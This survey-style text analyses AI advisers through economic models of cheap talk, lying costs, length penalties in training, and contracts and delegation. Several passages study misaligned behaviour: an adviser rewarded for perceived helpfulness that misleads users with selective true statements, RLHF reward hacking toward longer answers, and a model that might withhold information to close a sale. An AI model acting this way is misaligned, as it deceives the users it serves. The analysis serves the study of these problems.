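With k = 1, both players do better than under free talk. The adviser gains because its reports become credible and the lying cost applies only to the exaggeration, whereas the cost of burning money applies to the whole claim. As k rises further, exaggeration shrinks and the adviser's loss approaches 0.04, its loss if it could commit to the truth. A weak lying cost can leave the adviser worse off than free talk, as it does at k = 0.1. When k is 0.0175 or less, the two-interval equilibrium still exists, and in it the adviser always claims the highest state and uses free wording to distinguish "low" from "high".

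The adviser faces a similar cost when the user might be gullible. If she takes reports literally with probability g, an extreme claim may lead her to take a more extreme action than the adviser wants. The paper shows that this risk is equivalent to a lying cost of strength g/(1 − g), except that the least costly report is the adviser's preferred action rather than the truth.

### Honesty measured against a private standard

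An analyst who justifies a forecast with an in-house model incurs a cost for departing from that model, even if the model is wrong. *Private Languages* (Bertomeu, 2026) studies reports of this kind. The adviser knows the state and has an *anchor*, the report it would make if it did not want to influence anyone. The user cannot see the anchor, and the adviser's reporting cost grows with the report's distance from it.

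Bertomeu shows that reports can approach full revelation as this cost approaches zero, although at a cost of exactly zero the game is ordinary cheap talk. The next table uses his formulas for a normally distributed state with variance 1. The anchor is the state plus independent noise with variance 1, and the adviser's bias is 0.2. Losses are half the squared error, and the reporting cost is c/2 times the squared distance between the report and the anchor.

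| Strength of the cost (c) | Uncertainty the report removes | Average exaggeration | Adviser's reporting cost | Adviser's total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72% | 0.12 | 0.06 | 0.22 |
| 0.1 | 99% | 1.82 | 0.21 | 0.23 |
| 0.01 | 99.99% | 19.80 | 1.97 | 1.99 |

A very strict cost would make the adviser report its anchor, noise included, so the report would remove only half of the user's uncertainty. With a weaker cost, the adviser spreads its reports over a wider range. At c = 0.1, a change in the state moves the report about ten times as much as an equal change in the noise, so the noise hardly matters. The user benefits, but at c = 0.01 the adviser loses almost four times the 0.52 it would lose under babbling.

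When the state is bounded, the adviser's expense stays finite as the cost approaches zero. In the email example, Bertomeu's formula gives a limit of 0.2, which is also the average amount the adviser spends when it reveals everything by burning money.

The result requires a scale with no upper limit. On the scale from 0 to 1, the free-talk outcome remained possible at a lying cost of 0.0175 or less, because the adviser could not claim more than 1. Bertomeu also considers only equilibria in which the user's action rises smoothly with the report, and the convergence to full revelation requires a further assumption about how these equilibria behave as the lying cost falls. Private anchors don't always help, since both players prefer free talk to a combination of free labels and anchored numbers when their interests are close enough.

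### A second adviser with the opposite bias

Lying costs also change what a user gains from a second opinion. *A Case for Competition in Information Provision* (Sanesi and Vaccari, 2026) models a user who chooses whether to act, when acting is right only if the state is above zero. One adviser is biased towards acting. The paper examines whether the user benefits from adding a second adviser who observes the same state and is biased against acting.

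Suppose there is a single adviser and all states near zero are equally likely. Acting in state ω is worth ω to the user and ω + 1 to the adviser, and a report that misses the truth by d costs the adviser d²/2. In the adviser's best equilibrium, it reports 0.5 whenever the state is between −0.5 and 0.5. At −0.5, acting is worth 0.5 to the adviser and the false report costs it 0.5, so it will not exaggerate from any lower state. The user acts on every report of 0.5 and is wrong half the time, when the state is negative.

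A second adviser can contradict the first, but it may also lie. Sanesi and Vaccari find that both advisers tell the truth when the state is far enough from zero, and randomise between truthful and false reports when it is close. As lying becomes more costly for the second adviser, its distortions disappear, but it still restrains the first. The user therefore gains from competition once that cost is high enough. She also gains when the two advisers are mirror images.

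These comparisons depend on which equilibrium the players reach. A user who is sceptical enough of a lone adviser can get almost full information from it, and may then do worse with two advisers. Sanesi and Vaccari use the same rule to select equilibria in both cases, and under that rule the lone adviser misleads her as in the example. Even then, adding a second adviser can lower the players' combined payoff, which also includes the advisers' interests in the decision and their reporting costs.

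Free messages give no comparable assurance. According to earlier research that Sanesi and Vaccari review, adding a second adviser whose messages are also free may help, depending on the advisers' preferences and speaking order and on the number of dimensions of the state. Collina and colleagues obtained their guarantee without lying costs, but their advisers commit in advance to rules of conversation.

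### A fee on promises in the laboratory

*Cheap Talk Is Not Cheap* (Kirchsteiger, Legros and Aghadadashli, 2021) tested whether a cost makes messages more useful. Both players in its game have private information and both act, so it is not strictly an advice game, but it isolates the effect of charging for a message.

Two players each decide whether to cooperate. A "cooperative" player earns 50 if both cooperate, 20 if neither does, 10 for cooperating alone and 24 when only the other cooperates. A "selfish" player earns only 22 when both cooperate and always does better by refusing. Each player is equally likely to be either type and knows only their own. Before acting, they may be able to send the message "I will cooperate", which does not bind them.

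A fee of 3 for this message should separate cooperative players from selfish ones because they gain different amounts from being believed. Persuading the other player to cooperate can raise a cooperative player's earnings by 30, but a selfish player's by only 4. Half the time, the other player is also selfish and should refuse to cooperate whatever the message promises, so a selfish player can expect to gain at most 2 and should not pay 3. In the standard theory, cooperative players can earn at most 32 on average with the fee, and at most 30 with free messages or no messages.

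The researchers assigned 200 participants to one of three versions, each lasting 15 rounds with changing partners.

| | No messages | Free messages | Fee of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative players who promised | n/a | 82% | 49% |
| Selfish players who promised | n/a | 43% | 4% |
| Cooperative pairs who both cooperated | n/a | 81% | 63% |
| Cooperative players' average earnings | 21.7 | 30.8 | 26.8 |

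The fee made promises more credible. These rates imply that 92% of promises came from cooperative players when there was a fee, compared with 66% when promises were free. But silence became harder to interpret, because half of the cooperative players did not pay. Guessing that every promise came from a cooperative player and every silence from a selfish one would have been right 72% of the time with the fee and 70% without it.

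Cooperative players earned about 4 points less with the fee than with free promises. The payments account for at most 1.5 points of the difference, and the rest reflects less successful cooperation.

Free promises worked better than predicted because more than half of the selfish players did not make them, even though a false promise would have earned them more. Kirchsteiger and colleagues explain this with a model in which half of all players refuse to break a promise. These players are already averse to lying, and the fee mostly deters honest players from speaking. The case for charging is stronger when players have no such aversion. An AI adviser may or may not have acquired one in training, so we can't tell from the experiment whether a fee would improve its messages.

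### Length when writing is almost free

A long, careful message used to work as burned money because it took time that a writer with little to gain was unlikely to spend. Language models have removed much of the time needed. In Anaïs Galdin and Jesse Silbert's study of the jobs site Freelancer.com, described in an article reposted by The Living Library, the median cover letter was 79 words long before language models, and letters grew longer after ChatGPT appeared. Employers there receive about 60 applications within minutes, according to Tuck School of Business' *What Happens to Hiring When AI Writes Job Applications?*, so they have good reason to want a quick test of quality.

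Writing can improve without becoming better evidence about the writer. *Labor market signals* (2026) reports that language models improved cover letters, especially those of weaker applicants, but did not lead to more interviews. The models mostly improved standard passages that recruiters give little weight. Recruiters who learned that applicants were using language models placed more value on good letters written by people.

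Whether AI help makes it harder to judge a writer's expertise depends on whom it helps most. *Does AI Cheapen Talk?* models a pitch as the sum of the writer's expertise, effort, luck and a boost from AI that varies between writers. Suppose expertise and luck each have a variance of 1 and the boost has a variance of 2. Without AI, the evaluator's average squared error in estimating expertise is 0.50. With AI, the error rises to 0.75 if the boost is unrelated to expertise, but falls to 0.33 if experts tend to get a larger boost and the covariance between boost and expertise is 1. The error is the same with and without AI when that covariance is about 0.62.

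In the paper's experiments, job candidates and entrepreneurs wrote pitches with and without ChatGPT. Access to ChatGPT increased evaluators' errors by 4% to 9% on average and raised their demand for costlier evidence, such as background checks, by about 6% to 9%. Among writers from countries where English is not the main language, AI helped experts more than others, and evaluators became more accurate. These writers differed in the quality of the text they could produce with AI, rather than its length.

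Length alone stops being evidence when every adviser can write long messages at almost no cost. In principle, an adviser could compensate by writing more. In the email example, it must burn 0.4 to prove the highest state, which takes 400 words if each word costs it 0.001 and 40,000 if each costs 0.00001.

Those words would be costly to the user too. If a word costs her p and the adviser q, every unit the adviser burns costs her p/q. Full revelation requires the adviser to burn 0.2 on average and is worth 0.0833 more to her than no advice, so she accepts it only if p is less than about 42% of q. She reads slowly and may pay by the token, while an AI adviser writes at almost no cost, so p will usually be far above that limit. A penalty for false claims avoids this problem because it depends on what the adviser says, not on how much it writes.

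## Advisers rewarded for how the conversation looks

A penalty for false claims cannot stop an adviser from misleading the user with true ones. An adviser whose payoff depends only on the transcript may mislead her this way even though it has no stake in her decision. Immorlica and colleagues point out that developers typically evaluate chatbots on correctness, relevance and perceived helpfulness, and so optimise them for these qualities. An evaluator can judge all three from the conversation, before anyone knows how the user's decision turned out.

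### True statements that are worth nothing

In Immorlica and colleagues' example, a user chooses between two products. Product A is always worth 0 to her. Product B has two features, each of which is good or bad with equal probability, independently of the other. B is worth 2 if both features are good and −1 otherwise. The adviser knows both features but can describe only one in its reply. Without advice, B is worth 2/4 − 3/4 = −0.25 on average, so she chooses A.

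The adviser never lies, because a false statement would give it a payoff of minus infinity. For a true statement, its payoff is the *perceived helpfulness*, which is how much the revealed feature appears to improve the user's best choice. This assumes the other feature is still equally likely to be good or bad. If the revealed feature is good, B appears to be worth (2 − 1)/2 = 0.5, so switching from A looks like a gain of 0.5. If it is bad, she stays with A and the adviser gets zero.

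The adviser therefore mentions a good feature whenever there is one, which happens in three of the four equally likely cases. A user who understands this learns from "the first feature is good" only that the features are not both bad. B is worth 2 in one of the three remaining cases and −1 in the other two, for an average of 0. Her expected payoff is 0 whichever product she chooses, as it was without the adviser, so the advice has zero value and she does not ask for it at any positive price.

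The next table, an original calculation, compares three rules the adviser could follow when choosing which feature to mention.

| Feature the adviser mentions | Average perceived helpfulness | Value of advice |
|---|---|---|
| A good one, if there is one | 0.375 | 0 |
| One chosen at random | 0.250 | 0.25 |
| A bad one, if there is one | 0.125 | 0.50 |

Ranking the rules by perceived helpfulness puts them in the wrong order. Bad news is the most useful to the user because one bad feature is enough to rule out B. If the adviser always reports a bad feature when there is one, a report of a good feature proves that both features are good.

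The value of zero assumes that the adviser mentions each feature equally often when both are good. If it always mentioned the first, "the second feature is good" would reveal that the first was bad, and the advice would be worth 0.25. The result also depends on how much a good version of B is worth. The advice remains worthless when that value is anywhere between 1 and 2, but is worth 0.125 when it is 2.5.

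The adviser is biased towards saying whatever would change the user's mind. If a good version of B were worth 4, she would buy B without advice, and mentioning a good feature would earn the adviser nothing. The adviser would then report a bad feature whenever it could, and the user would learn everything she needed.

### Charging the adviser for each feature

The following extension is also original. Let the adviser reveal neither feature, one or both, and charge it q for each feature it reveals. Revealing two good features has a perceived helpfulness of 2, because the user then knows that B is worth 2. The adviser's options are:

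- If both features are good, it earns 2 − 2q by revealing both, 0.5 − q by revealing one, and 0 by staying silent.
- If only one is good, it earns 0.5 − q by revealing that one alone and 0 by staying silent. Any message that includes the bad feature earns less than 0.
- If both are bad, every message earns less than silence.

None of these payoffs depends on how the user responds, so one table can cover both a user who understands the adviser's incentives and one who takes each message at face value. Gains are calculated before subtracting any price the user pays.

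| Charge (q) | Both features good | One feature good | Average features sent | Gain, rational user | Gain, face-value user |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Between 0 and 0.5 | Sends both | Sends the good one | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Between 0.5 and 1 | Sends both | Silent | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Above 1 | Silent | Silent | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When q is below 0.5, a rational user who hears about one good feature infers that the other is bad, because the adviser mentions both when both are good. She buys B only when it is good, which is worth 2/4 = 0.5 to her. The adviser sends one feature on average, so she consults the adviser at any price p up to 0.5 per feature. When q is between 0.5 and 1, she learns as much from half as many features and consults at any price up to 1. At a price of 0.3, her net gain is 0.20 in the first range and 0.35 in the second.

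The face-value user benefits more from the higher charge. When q is below 0.5, she buys B after hearing about a single good feature. She gains 2 in one case and loses 1 in two others, so she gains 0 on average, and any price leaves her worse off than not asking. A charge above 0.5 makes these half-truths unprofitable for the adviser.

For the rational user, the improvement from 0 to 0.5 comes from lifting the one-feature limit. If the limit stayed, no charge would help her. A single good feature would earn the adviser 0.5 − q whether or not the other was good, so the charge could not separate the two cases. Without the limit, the adviser can earn 2 before the charge when B is good but only 0.5 when it is half good.

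These results depend on several assumptions:

- The adviser cannot lie.
- The rational user knows that B has two features, what the adviser earns and roughly what it pays. Otherwise she could not interpret an omission.
- Whoever scores the adviser takes its messages at face value. A scorer who recognised half-truths would not reward them.
- The face-value user treats silence as no news and therefore chooses A. If she bought B by default, silence would not protect her.
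- The charge suits the product. If a good version of B is worth V, with V between 1 and 3, the useful range for q runs from (V − 1)/2 to V/2. This is 0.2 to 0.7 when V is 1.4, and 0.9 to 1.4 when V is 2.8. A charge of 0.8 on both products would silence the adviser about the first and leave the half-truths about the second.

### How training came to reward length

Developers often train language models by *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). People compare answers, a *reward model* learns to predict their preferences, and the developers train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Like perceived helpfulness, the score depends on the transcript.

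Research published by 2024 had found that this training made answers longer, according to *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication* (Vaduguru, Hua and colleagues, 2025). The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) traces the problem to raters who find complex answers hard to evaluate. Reward models learn from these raters' choices to favour length, and language models then learn to write longer answers because they reliably score higher, whether or not they are more accurate.

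The effect is large in recent models too. In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, Li, Lou and colleagues (2026) trained the open model Qwen3-8B against a reward model with no control on length. Its average answer on one chat benchmark grew from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens, while its quality score rose from 77.2 to 90.6. On a second benchmark, answers from the smaller Qwen3-4B grew from 737 to 1,993 tokens, and its score fell from 40.1 to 33.9.

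### Penalties on length

The obvious remedy is to subtract λ times the answer's length from its reward, which makes λ the training counterpart of q. Li and colleagues found that this consistently degraded performance at the values of λ they tried. Their training method generates a group of answers to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If every answer in the group fails, the penalty still reinforces the shortest one, so the model can improve its reward by writing less without doing the task any better. Similarly, the product adviser stops speaking altogether when q exceeds 1.

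Li and colleagues instead multiply the reward by

1 / (1 + α × length / average length in the group),

where α sets the strength of the penalty. A failed answer with a reward of zero then gains nothing from being short. With this rule, Qwen3-8B's answers averaged 1,178 tokens on the first benchmark, almost the same as before training, and its score reached 92.8.

In the product example, however, the multiplier would not stop the half-truths. A single good feature has a perceived helpfulness of 0.5, and multiplying this by any positive number still gives more than zero, the score for silence. The adviser would send the half-truth at every α, and the face-value user would gain nothing. Subtracting a charge between 0.5 and 1 prevents this by making the half-truth's score negative, but it can also stop the adviser from sending a helpful message whose small positive score is accurate.

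*Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes another form of control, which Nvidia used for a model it released in December 2025. The method adjusts rewards to favour answers that are shorter than others to the same prompt, and only high-quality answers can earn an extra bonus for brevity. Verbosity fell by 30% during training without a loss of accuracy.

Weng, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude*, identify a problem with both methods. Adjusting rewards for length also moves the group's average, so an answer that was slightly better than average can end up below it, and training then discourages that answer. When they applied Li and colleagues' rule to stored groups of answers, this reversal affected 11.73% of cases with finely graded scores and 0.30% with pass-or-fail scores. Chat answers usually receive graded scores.

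Weng and colleagues' method first uses quality alone to decide which answers are better than average. It then gives extra reinforcement to the shorter ones among them, especially when their quality is similar. They compared the three methods on two models, at settings that made answers about 30% shorter than training on quality alone. Their method kept 98.4% to 102.0% of the average quality gain from training, while the other two kept 68.3% to 75.5%. This conflicts with Li and colleagues' finding that their rule sacrifices nothing, although the two groups used different training prompts and tests.

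"Quality" in this comparison is partly a reward model's score. Training on the quality score alone raised GLM-4.7-Flash from 28.3 to 60.2 on difficult prompts and from 47.5 to 80.6 on creative writing, but lowered its score for following instructions from 53.0 to 40.1. That score was 39.0 with Weng and colleagues' length control, which preserves the reward model's judgments, including its mistakes.

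Developers apply length penalties in some training runs but not others. *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026) describes five training runs on a later Nvidia model. The run for using software tools penalised long turns. The run for following constraints penalised answers longer than 32,768 tokens, but only if their reward was no better than the group's average. This penalty rose to at most 0.25 over the next 16,384 tokens. The runs for software engineering and reading charts used neither penalty.

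### Rewarding success as well as brevity

Vaduguru and colleagues trained models to use fewer words without assigning a numerical value to brevity. In their game, a speaker describes one of four images and a listener guesses which one it is. The pair plays 20 rounds with the same images, so each image is described five times. People who play such games develop shorthand, but earlier studies found that language models keep writing full descriptions.

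In training, one model played the speaker and another the listener. In each round, the speaker produced four descriptions, and the researchers identified the shortest one that led to a correct guess. They then trained the speaker to prefer it to every longer description and to every description that led to a wrong guess, even a shorter one.

The researchers tested the trained speakers with human listeners, in 126 games with photographs and 120 with abstract shapes. Over a game with photographs, descriptions became 41% shorter and listeners' success rose by about 15%. With shapes, descriptions became 29% shorter and success rose by 27%. Listeners also had less work to do, and by the fourth repetition of an image they responded 52% faster for photographs and 35% faster for shapes.

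Both parts of the objective, success and brevity, were necessary. Speakers trained only for success were more accurate, but their messages were much longer and grew by a further 7% during the game. When speakers were trained only for brevity, the listener, which was another AI model in this test, guessed at close to chance.

The speaker's reward depended on what the listener did, so it could not gain from a description that only sounded helpful. The same outcome was also best for both players. Vaduguru and colleagues warn that a model trained to be efficient in a different setting might sell a product in a short conversation by withholding important information, as the adviser in the product example does.

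### Agents that pay to speak

When several AI agents work on a problem together, each agent's messages use tokens and take up the other agents' attention. In *Cost-Effective Communication*, Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) make the agents bid for the right to speak. Each agent drafts a message, and a trained network predicts how much it would help the team. The bid is this prediction, adjusted for the average of all the drafts and divided by the message's length. An auctioneer then selects the set of messages with the highest total bid that fits within a token budget.

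Each winner pays the amount by which its message reduces the total of the other agents' winning bids, and training subtracts this payment from the winner's reward. Suppose three agents bid 5, 3 and 2 to send 60 tokens each. If the budget is 100 tokens, only the first agent speaks, and it pays 3 because it displaced the second. If the budget is 200 tokens, all three speak and pay nothing. So the amount the adviser pays depends on how scarce the listeners' capacity is, whereas q in the product example is fixed.

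Fan and colleagues tested the system with a 2023 version of GPT-4, dividing the necessary information among the agents so that none could solve a problem alone. The system answered 96.2% of a set of school mathematics problems correctly and used 6.2 million tokens. The best competing multi-agent system answered 95.8% correctly with 7.5 million, and two systems with less restricted discussion used 22 and 26 million. A single model used 3.5 million tokens but answered only 85.4% correctly.

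When the training reward left out the payment charged to speakers, the team's average token use across two tests nearly doubled, from 3.22 million to 6.23 million. Accuracy fell by 6.8 percentage points on general knowledge and 7.9 on mathematics. Fan and colleagues attribute the drop in accuracy to information overload.

Agents also adapted to the budget. With 100,000 tokens for the general-knowledge test, they stayed silent 33% to 40% of the time, depending on the subject, and sent a full message at most 7% of the time. With a million tokens, they stayed silent only 3% to 6% of the time and sent a full message 31% to 49% of the time. All the agents had the same goal, so the experiment does not test whether an auction would restrain a biased adviser.

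### When demanding brevity reduces accuracy

Users and developers can also simply instruct a model to be brief. The effect on accuracy depends on what the missing words were doing.

*Phare* (Le Jeune, Malézieux and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 models on questions, some of them based on satire and misinformation, and compared neutral instructions with requests such as "Answer the question briefly". Asking for brevity significantly affected 11 of the models, reducing their resistance to misinformation by up to 20%. A model can accept a false premise in a few words, but it needs more to explain why the premise is wrong. Penalising length therefore favours agreeing with a false premise over correcting it.

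*Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (Hakim, 2026) found the opposite on other questions. Limiting answers to 50 words in mathematics and 10 in reading comprehension raised large models' accuracy from 40% to about 67%, because their longer answers had led them into errors. But Hakim ran this test on 115 problems, selected from 1,485 because small models had done better on them than large ones. The gain is therefore weak evidence about the other 92%. On questions that required combining information from several sentences, brevity did not narrow the gap between large and small models. Asking for the answer alone, with no reasoning, reduced accuracy for both.

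Developers can easily overlook the damage. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, on 16 April 2026 the company began instructing its coding agent to keep text between actions to 25 words or fewer and final responses to 100 or fewer, unless the task required more detail. Anthropic had tested the instruction for several weeks and found no problem. After users complained about declining quality, it ran a broader set of evaluations, and one showed a 3% drop for both Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. It withdrew the instruction on 20 April.

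Some of a model's text is reasoning for its own use, not a message to the user. Penalising the length of that reasoning can make the adviser less accurate as well as briefer. Li and colleagues report that training with a limit of about 4,000 tokens reduced a reasoning model's score on competition mathematics from 41.0 to 32.5, but barely changed its score on an easier set of problems, from 87.2 to 86.5. Their multiplicative rule, which has no fixed limit, raised the competition score to 44.0 while cutting average length from 12,885 tokens to 8,760. In the advice game, the user would want a penalty on the text she has to read, and would want the adviser to reason for as long as the extra accuracy was worth the cost of computing.

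### Training on what the user does

Immorlica and colleagues suggest that developers could avoid the problem in the product example by waiting until users have acted before asking how satisfied they are. An adviser rewarded for the user's actual payoff would report a bad feature whenever there was one, and its advice would be worth 0.5. This changes the model, because the adviser's payoff now depends on the user's action.

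*The Algorithmic Advantage* (Calvano, Possnig and Tolvanen, 2026) analyses what an adviser learns from this kind of feedback. The states are K evenly spaced points from 0 to 1, and the squared losses and bias b are the same as in the free-talk game. The adviser starts with no understanding of the game. It keeps a table with an estimated payoff for each combination of state and message, and updates an entry after each use. In each state, it usually sends the message with the highest estimate for that state but sometimes experiments. The user knows the adviser's current habits but cannot tell when it is experimenting, and she always responds as well as she can.

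When b is zero, the adviser cannot stay stuck in babbling. Suppose it happens to use one message slightly more often when the state is 0.9. The user then responds to that message with a slightly higher action. This suits the adviser in state 0.9, so it uses the message there more often. The higher action suits it badly in low states, so it stops using the message there, and the message comes to indicate a high state.

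Calvano and colleagues prove that if learning converges, it ends close to an equilibrium, and that with aligned interests only some equilibria are possible. Each message must cover an unbroken range of states, the middle state must have its own message, and neighbouring groups of states that share a message can differ in size by at most one. With 21 states, the worst language that fits these rules divides the ten states on each side of the middle into groups of one, two, three and four. It still gives the user 98% of the benefit of full revelation, and this guaranteed share approaches 100% as the number of states grows.

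In the main simulations, the adviser never reached full revelation, even when it started there. Because the adviser may be experimenting when it sends a message, the user responds cautiously, with an action closer to 0.5 than the message implies. The adviser learns to exaggerate to offset her caution, and ends up sending the same message for different extreme states. Reducing the randomness in the adviser's choices very slowly almost always led to full revelation.

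Calvano and colleagues prove that the adviser never settles on any equilibrium when its bias is more than half the distance between neighbouring states (0.025 when there are 21 states). In their simulations, with biases of 0.1 and 0.2, the adviser used the same message for all states above a cutoff. Below the cutoff, it revealed almost everything, but the meanings of its messages kept changing. In each state it learned to send the message it had used for a slightly higher state, the user adjusted, and the cycle repeated. Both players did better on average than in the best free-talk equilibrium, though the theorems do not establish this.

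Slower learning has the opposite effect here. The adviser's payoff eventually fell when its choices became less random more gradually. A developer who does not know whether the adviser is biased therefore cannot choose one schedule for reducing randomness that suits both cases. The results also require the user to keep up with the adviser's changing language. Calvano and colleagues conjecture that if she learned more slowly than the adviser, communication would be less informative and could collapse into babbling.

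The main model has no penalty for sending any message, but the researchers also tried a small penalty for departing from the natural vocabulary, in which the message for each state is its true value. The simulations produced the same general patterns, and the adviser learned to use the natural words, which would make its language easier for a new user to understand.

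## Contracts, delegation and limits on what can be reported

Developers can change an AI adviser's preferences by training it differently. A user usually can't, but she may be able to commit to paying for certain reports, acting on them in a certain way, or leaving the decision to the adviser. Economists study such commitments in *principal-agent* models, where an uninformed principal (here the user) sets terms for a better-informed agent (the adviser).

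### The revelation principle

If the user can commit to a payment and an action for every message she might receive, she only needs to consider schemes in which she asks the adviser for a full report and gives it no reason to lie. By the *revelation principle*, these schemes can produce any outcome that other schemes can.

The proof starts with any scheme and the adviser's best strategy in it. The user instead asks for a full report, uses it to work out which message the adviser would have sent under the old scheme, and promises to respond as she would have to that message. A lie could only get the adviser an outcome that it could have had under the old scheme but didn't choose. For example, suppose she lets an adviser with b = 0.2 choose any tone up to 0.8. It chooses ω + 0.2 where it can and 0.8 otherwise. She gets the same emails by asking for ω and promising to write at ω + 0.2 or 0.8,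 whichever is lower.

This argument assumes that reports are free and promises are binding. Under those assumptions, handing over the decision is never better than asking for a report.

If reports are costly, the new scheme produces the same emails but costs more. The tone is a point on a continuous scale, so reporting it exactly would take infinitely many bits, but a user who paid an honest adviser 0.01 per bit wanted only two bits. The principle doesn't help the user choose among short reports or decide whether to ask for one.

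If the user cannot commit to her action, a truthful adviser gives her information she will use against it. Krishna and Morgan (2008), in *Contracting for information under imperfect commitment*, study a user who can commit to payments but not to her action. Their working paper of the same title, Krishna and Morgan (2004), gives an example in which asking the adviser for the state is not enough. The state is either 0.25 or 0.75, with equal probability, and the bias is 1/6. The adviser can send one of three messages, for which the user pays it 1/6, 7/48 and nothing, respectively. In the low state it randomly sends the first or second, and in the high state the second or third. The user responds to the three messages with actions 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, respectively. A contract that only let the adviser name one of the two states would lead to at most two actions, so it could not reproduce this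 outcome.

When the state can be any point on a scale, Krishna and Morgan prove that it is again enough to ask the adviser for the state, although the adviser will not always report the true one. In some ranges it reports a random state from the same interval as the true one, so its report is as vague as an ordinary cheap-talk message.

### Paying for reports

Investment banks often work under contracts like these. The bank's fee depends on the deal its client makes, but the client remains free to choose the deal.

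An adviser that wants to exaggerate must be paid more for lower claims. In the email example, the lowest payment that makes it tell the truth in every state is 2b(1 − x) for a report of x. With b = 0.2, the adviser earns 0.4 for a report of 0 and nothing for a report of 1. The average payment is 0.2, the same amount that the adviser burned to reveal everything when it had to prove its own claims. Here the user pays it, and it is far more than the 0.0833 she would lose with no advice.

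Paying the adviser to reveal every state is never optimal for the user, even with other payoffs and distributions of the state. The payment for a truthful report near the top of the scale is close to zero, but if the adviser reveals those states, the user has to raise every payment for lower states to keep the adviser from reporting a top state instead.

The best contract in the email example therefore pays for exact reports below a cutoff and nothing above it. At b = 0.2 the cutoff is 0.238. The payment falls from 0.102 for a report of 0 to 0.007 at the cutoff. In higher states the adviser says only "high", and the user writes at 0.619. She pays 0.0130 on average and loses 0.0369 through errors, for a total of 0.0499, compared with 0.0608 under free talk.

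Krishna and Morgan prove that, in this setting, the user should never pay for an imprecise report and should pay in at most a quarter of states. The contract saves her the most, 0.0227, at a moderate bias of b = 1/4, where free talk stops conveying anything. The saving disappears at b = 1/2.

### Selling advice in pieces

Payment also raises a problem of timing. The user can refuse to pay once she has the information, and an adviser paid in advance can keep the money and stay silent. Economists call this risk *hold-up*. *Selling Information* (Hörner and Skrzypacz, 2016) analyses it for an agent who can prove her competence to a firm that may hire her. The paper shows when the agent should give away part of the information at the start and sell the rest little by little, so that neither side has much at stake at any one time. The agent still captures only part of the information's value unless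 a third party takes part.

The example of the email writer who was 80% sure of style A shows why the first reply may have to be free. That reply is useful to her only if she can buy a second. If the first is "B", the second is worth 2.68 to her, and an adviser that sets its price at that point will charge the full 2.68. She can foresee this, so she would pay nothing for the first reply. The first reply is "B" 35% of the time, so an adviser that gives it away can expect to earn 0.94, the full value of both replies.

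This calculation assumes that the user pays at the same time as she receives the second reply. If she pays in advance and writing takes the adviser some effort, the adviser does better to keep the last payment and write nothing. A user who expects this will not make the last payment, so the adviser has no reason to deliver the piece before it, and the same reasoning rules out each earlier exchange. Even a small effort of writing can therefore prevent a sale in instalments, unless the adviser has a reputation to protect or a third party holds the money until the adviser delivers.

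### Letting the adviser decide

The user can also stop asking for reports and let the adviser choose the tone. The adviser then writes at ω + b in every state, even where that is above the top of the scale. Her loss is b², or 0.04 when b is 0.2, compared with 0.0608 under free talk. The adviser's loss falls from 0.1008 to zero, and neither has to write or read a report.

When the user delegates, her error is exactly the adviser's bias, b, so her loss is b². Under free talk, the bias makes the adviser vague, and this vagueness harms her more than the bias would if she delegated. Her loss is then b² + 1/48 with two intervals and at least 8b²/3 with three or more. Delegation is therefore better for her than free talk at every bias for which free talk conveys any information.

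That is true up to b = 1/4. Above that, the user's alternative to delegating is to decide alone, with a loss of 1/12. Delegation remains better until b² reaches 1/12, at b ≈ 0.289. This limit equals the standard deviation of the user's initial beliefs about the state, so doubling the length of the scale would double the limit. *Authority and Communication in Organizations* (Dessein, 2002) shows more generally that a principal prefers delegation to communication as long as the conflict is not too large relative to her uncertainty.

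Charging for messages does not change this limit, because no one communicates at that level of bias anyway. A charge can, however, make delegating to a biased decision maker better for the user than consulting an honest adviser. At a price of 0.01 per bit, the user's lowest combined loss and message charge with honest reports was 0.0252. She would do better to delegate, without any report, to someone whose bias is below 0.159.

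She can do better still by setting a cap, ideally at 1 − b, or 0.8 here. In states above 0.6 the adviser then writes at 0.8, which is closer on average to what she wants than its free choice would be. The next table compares the arrangements, using Krishna and Morgan's solutions for the two that involve payment. The losses include any payment to the adviser, but not the cost of sending and reading messages.

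| Arrangement | What the user must commit to | Loss, b = 0.1 | Loss, b = 0.2 | Loss, b = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free talk | Nothing | 0.0308 | 0.0608 | 0.0833 |
| Payment for reports | Payments | 0.0247 | 0.0499 | 0.0691 |
| Full delegation | Never overriding the adviser | 0.0100 | 0.0400 | 0.0900 |
| Delegation with a cap | The cap, and never overriding below it | 0.0087 | 0.0293 | 0.0540 |
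| Delegation with a cap and payments | Both | 0.0085 | 0.0280 | 0.0495 |

Paying for reports beats full delegation only when the bias b is above 0.244. Once the user can commit to a cap, payments add very little at low biases, improving her result by only 0.0013 at b = 0.2. Most of the benefit comes from her promise not to interfere.

Krishna and Morgan rule out negative payments, so none of these arrangements lets the user charge the adviser. In Hertel and Smith's model, the long message costs the adviser q. At b = 0.2, talk is better for the user than full delegation once q exceeds about 0.062, and better than the best cap once q exceeds about 0.108. At those values of q, however, the adviser would prefer no communication.

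### When the report is too short

The revelation principle implies that a user who can commit does as well with reports as with a cap. This changes if the report has a limited length. Let the adviser send only one bit, and let the user commit to one tone for each answer. With b = 0.2, her best promise is to write at 0.29 after "low" and 0.71 after "high". The adviser says "low" when the state is below 0.3, and her loss is 0.0392. A cap of 0.8 gives her 0.0293, because the adviser uses everything it knows when it chooses the tone. (These figures are an original calculation.)

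Melumad, Mookherjee and Reichelstein made this kind of argument about firms in the 1990s. They compared a principal who contracts directly with two agents to one who contracts with only one of them, a manager, who then deals with the other. If contracts can distinguish only a few contingencies, delegation gives the principal less control but lets the manager respond to details that would not fit into a report. This flexibility can be worth more than the lost control.

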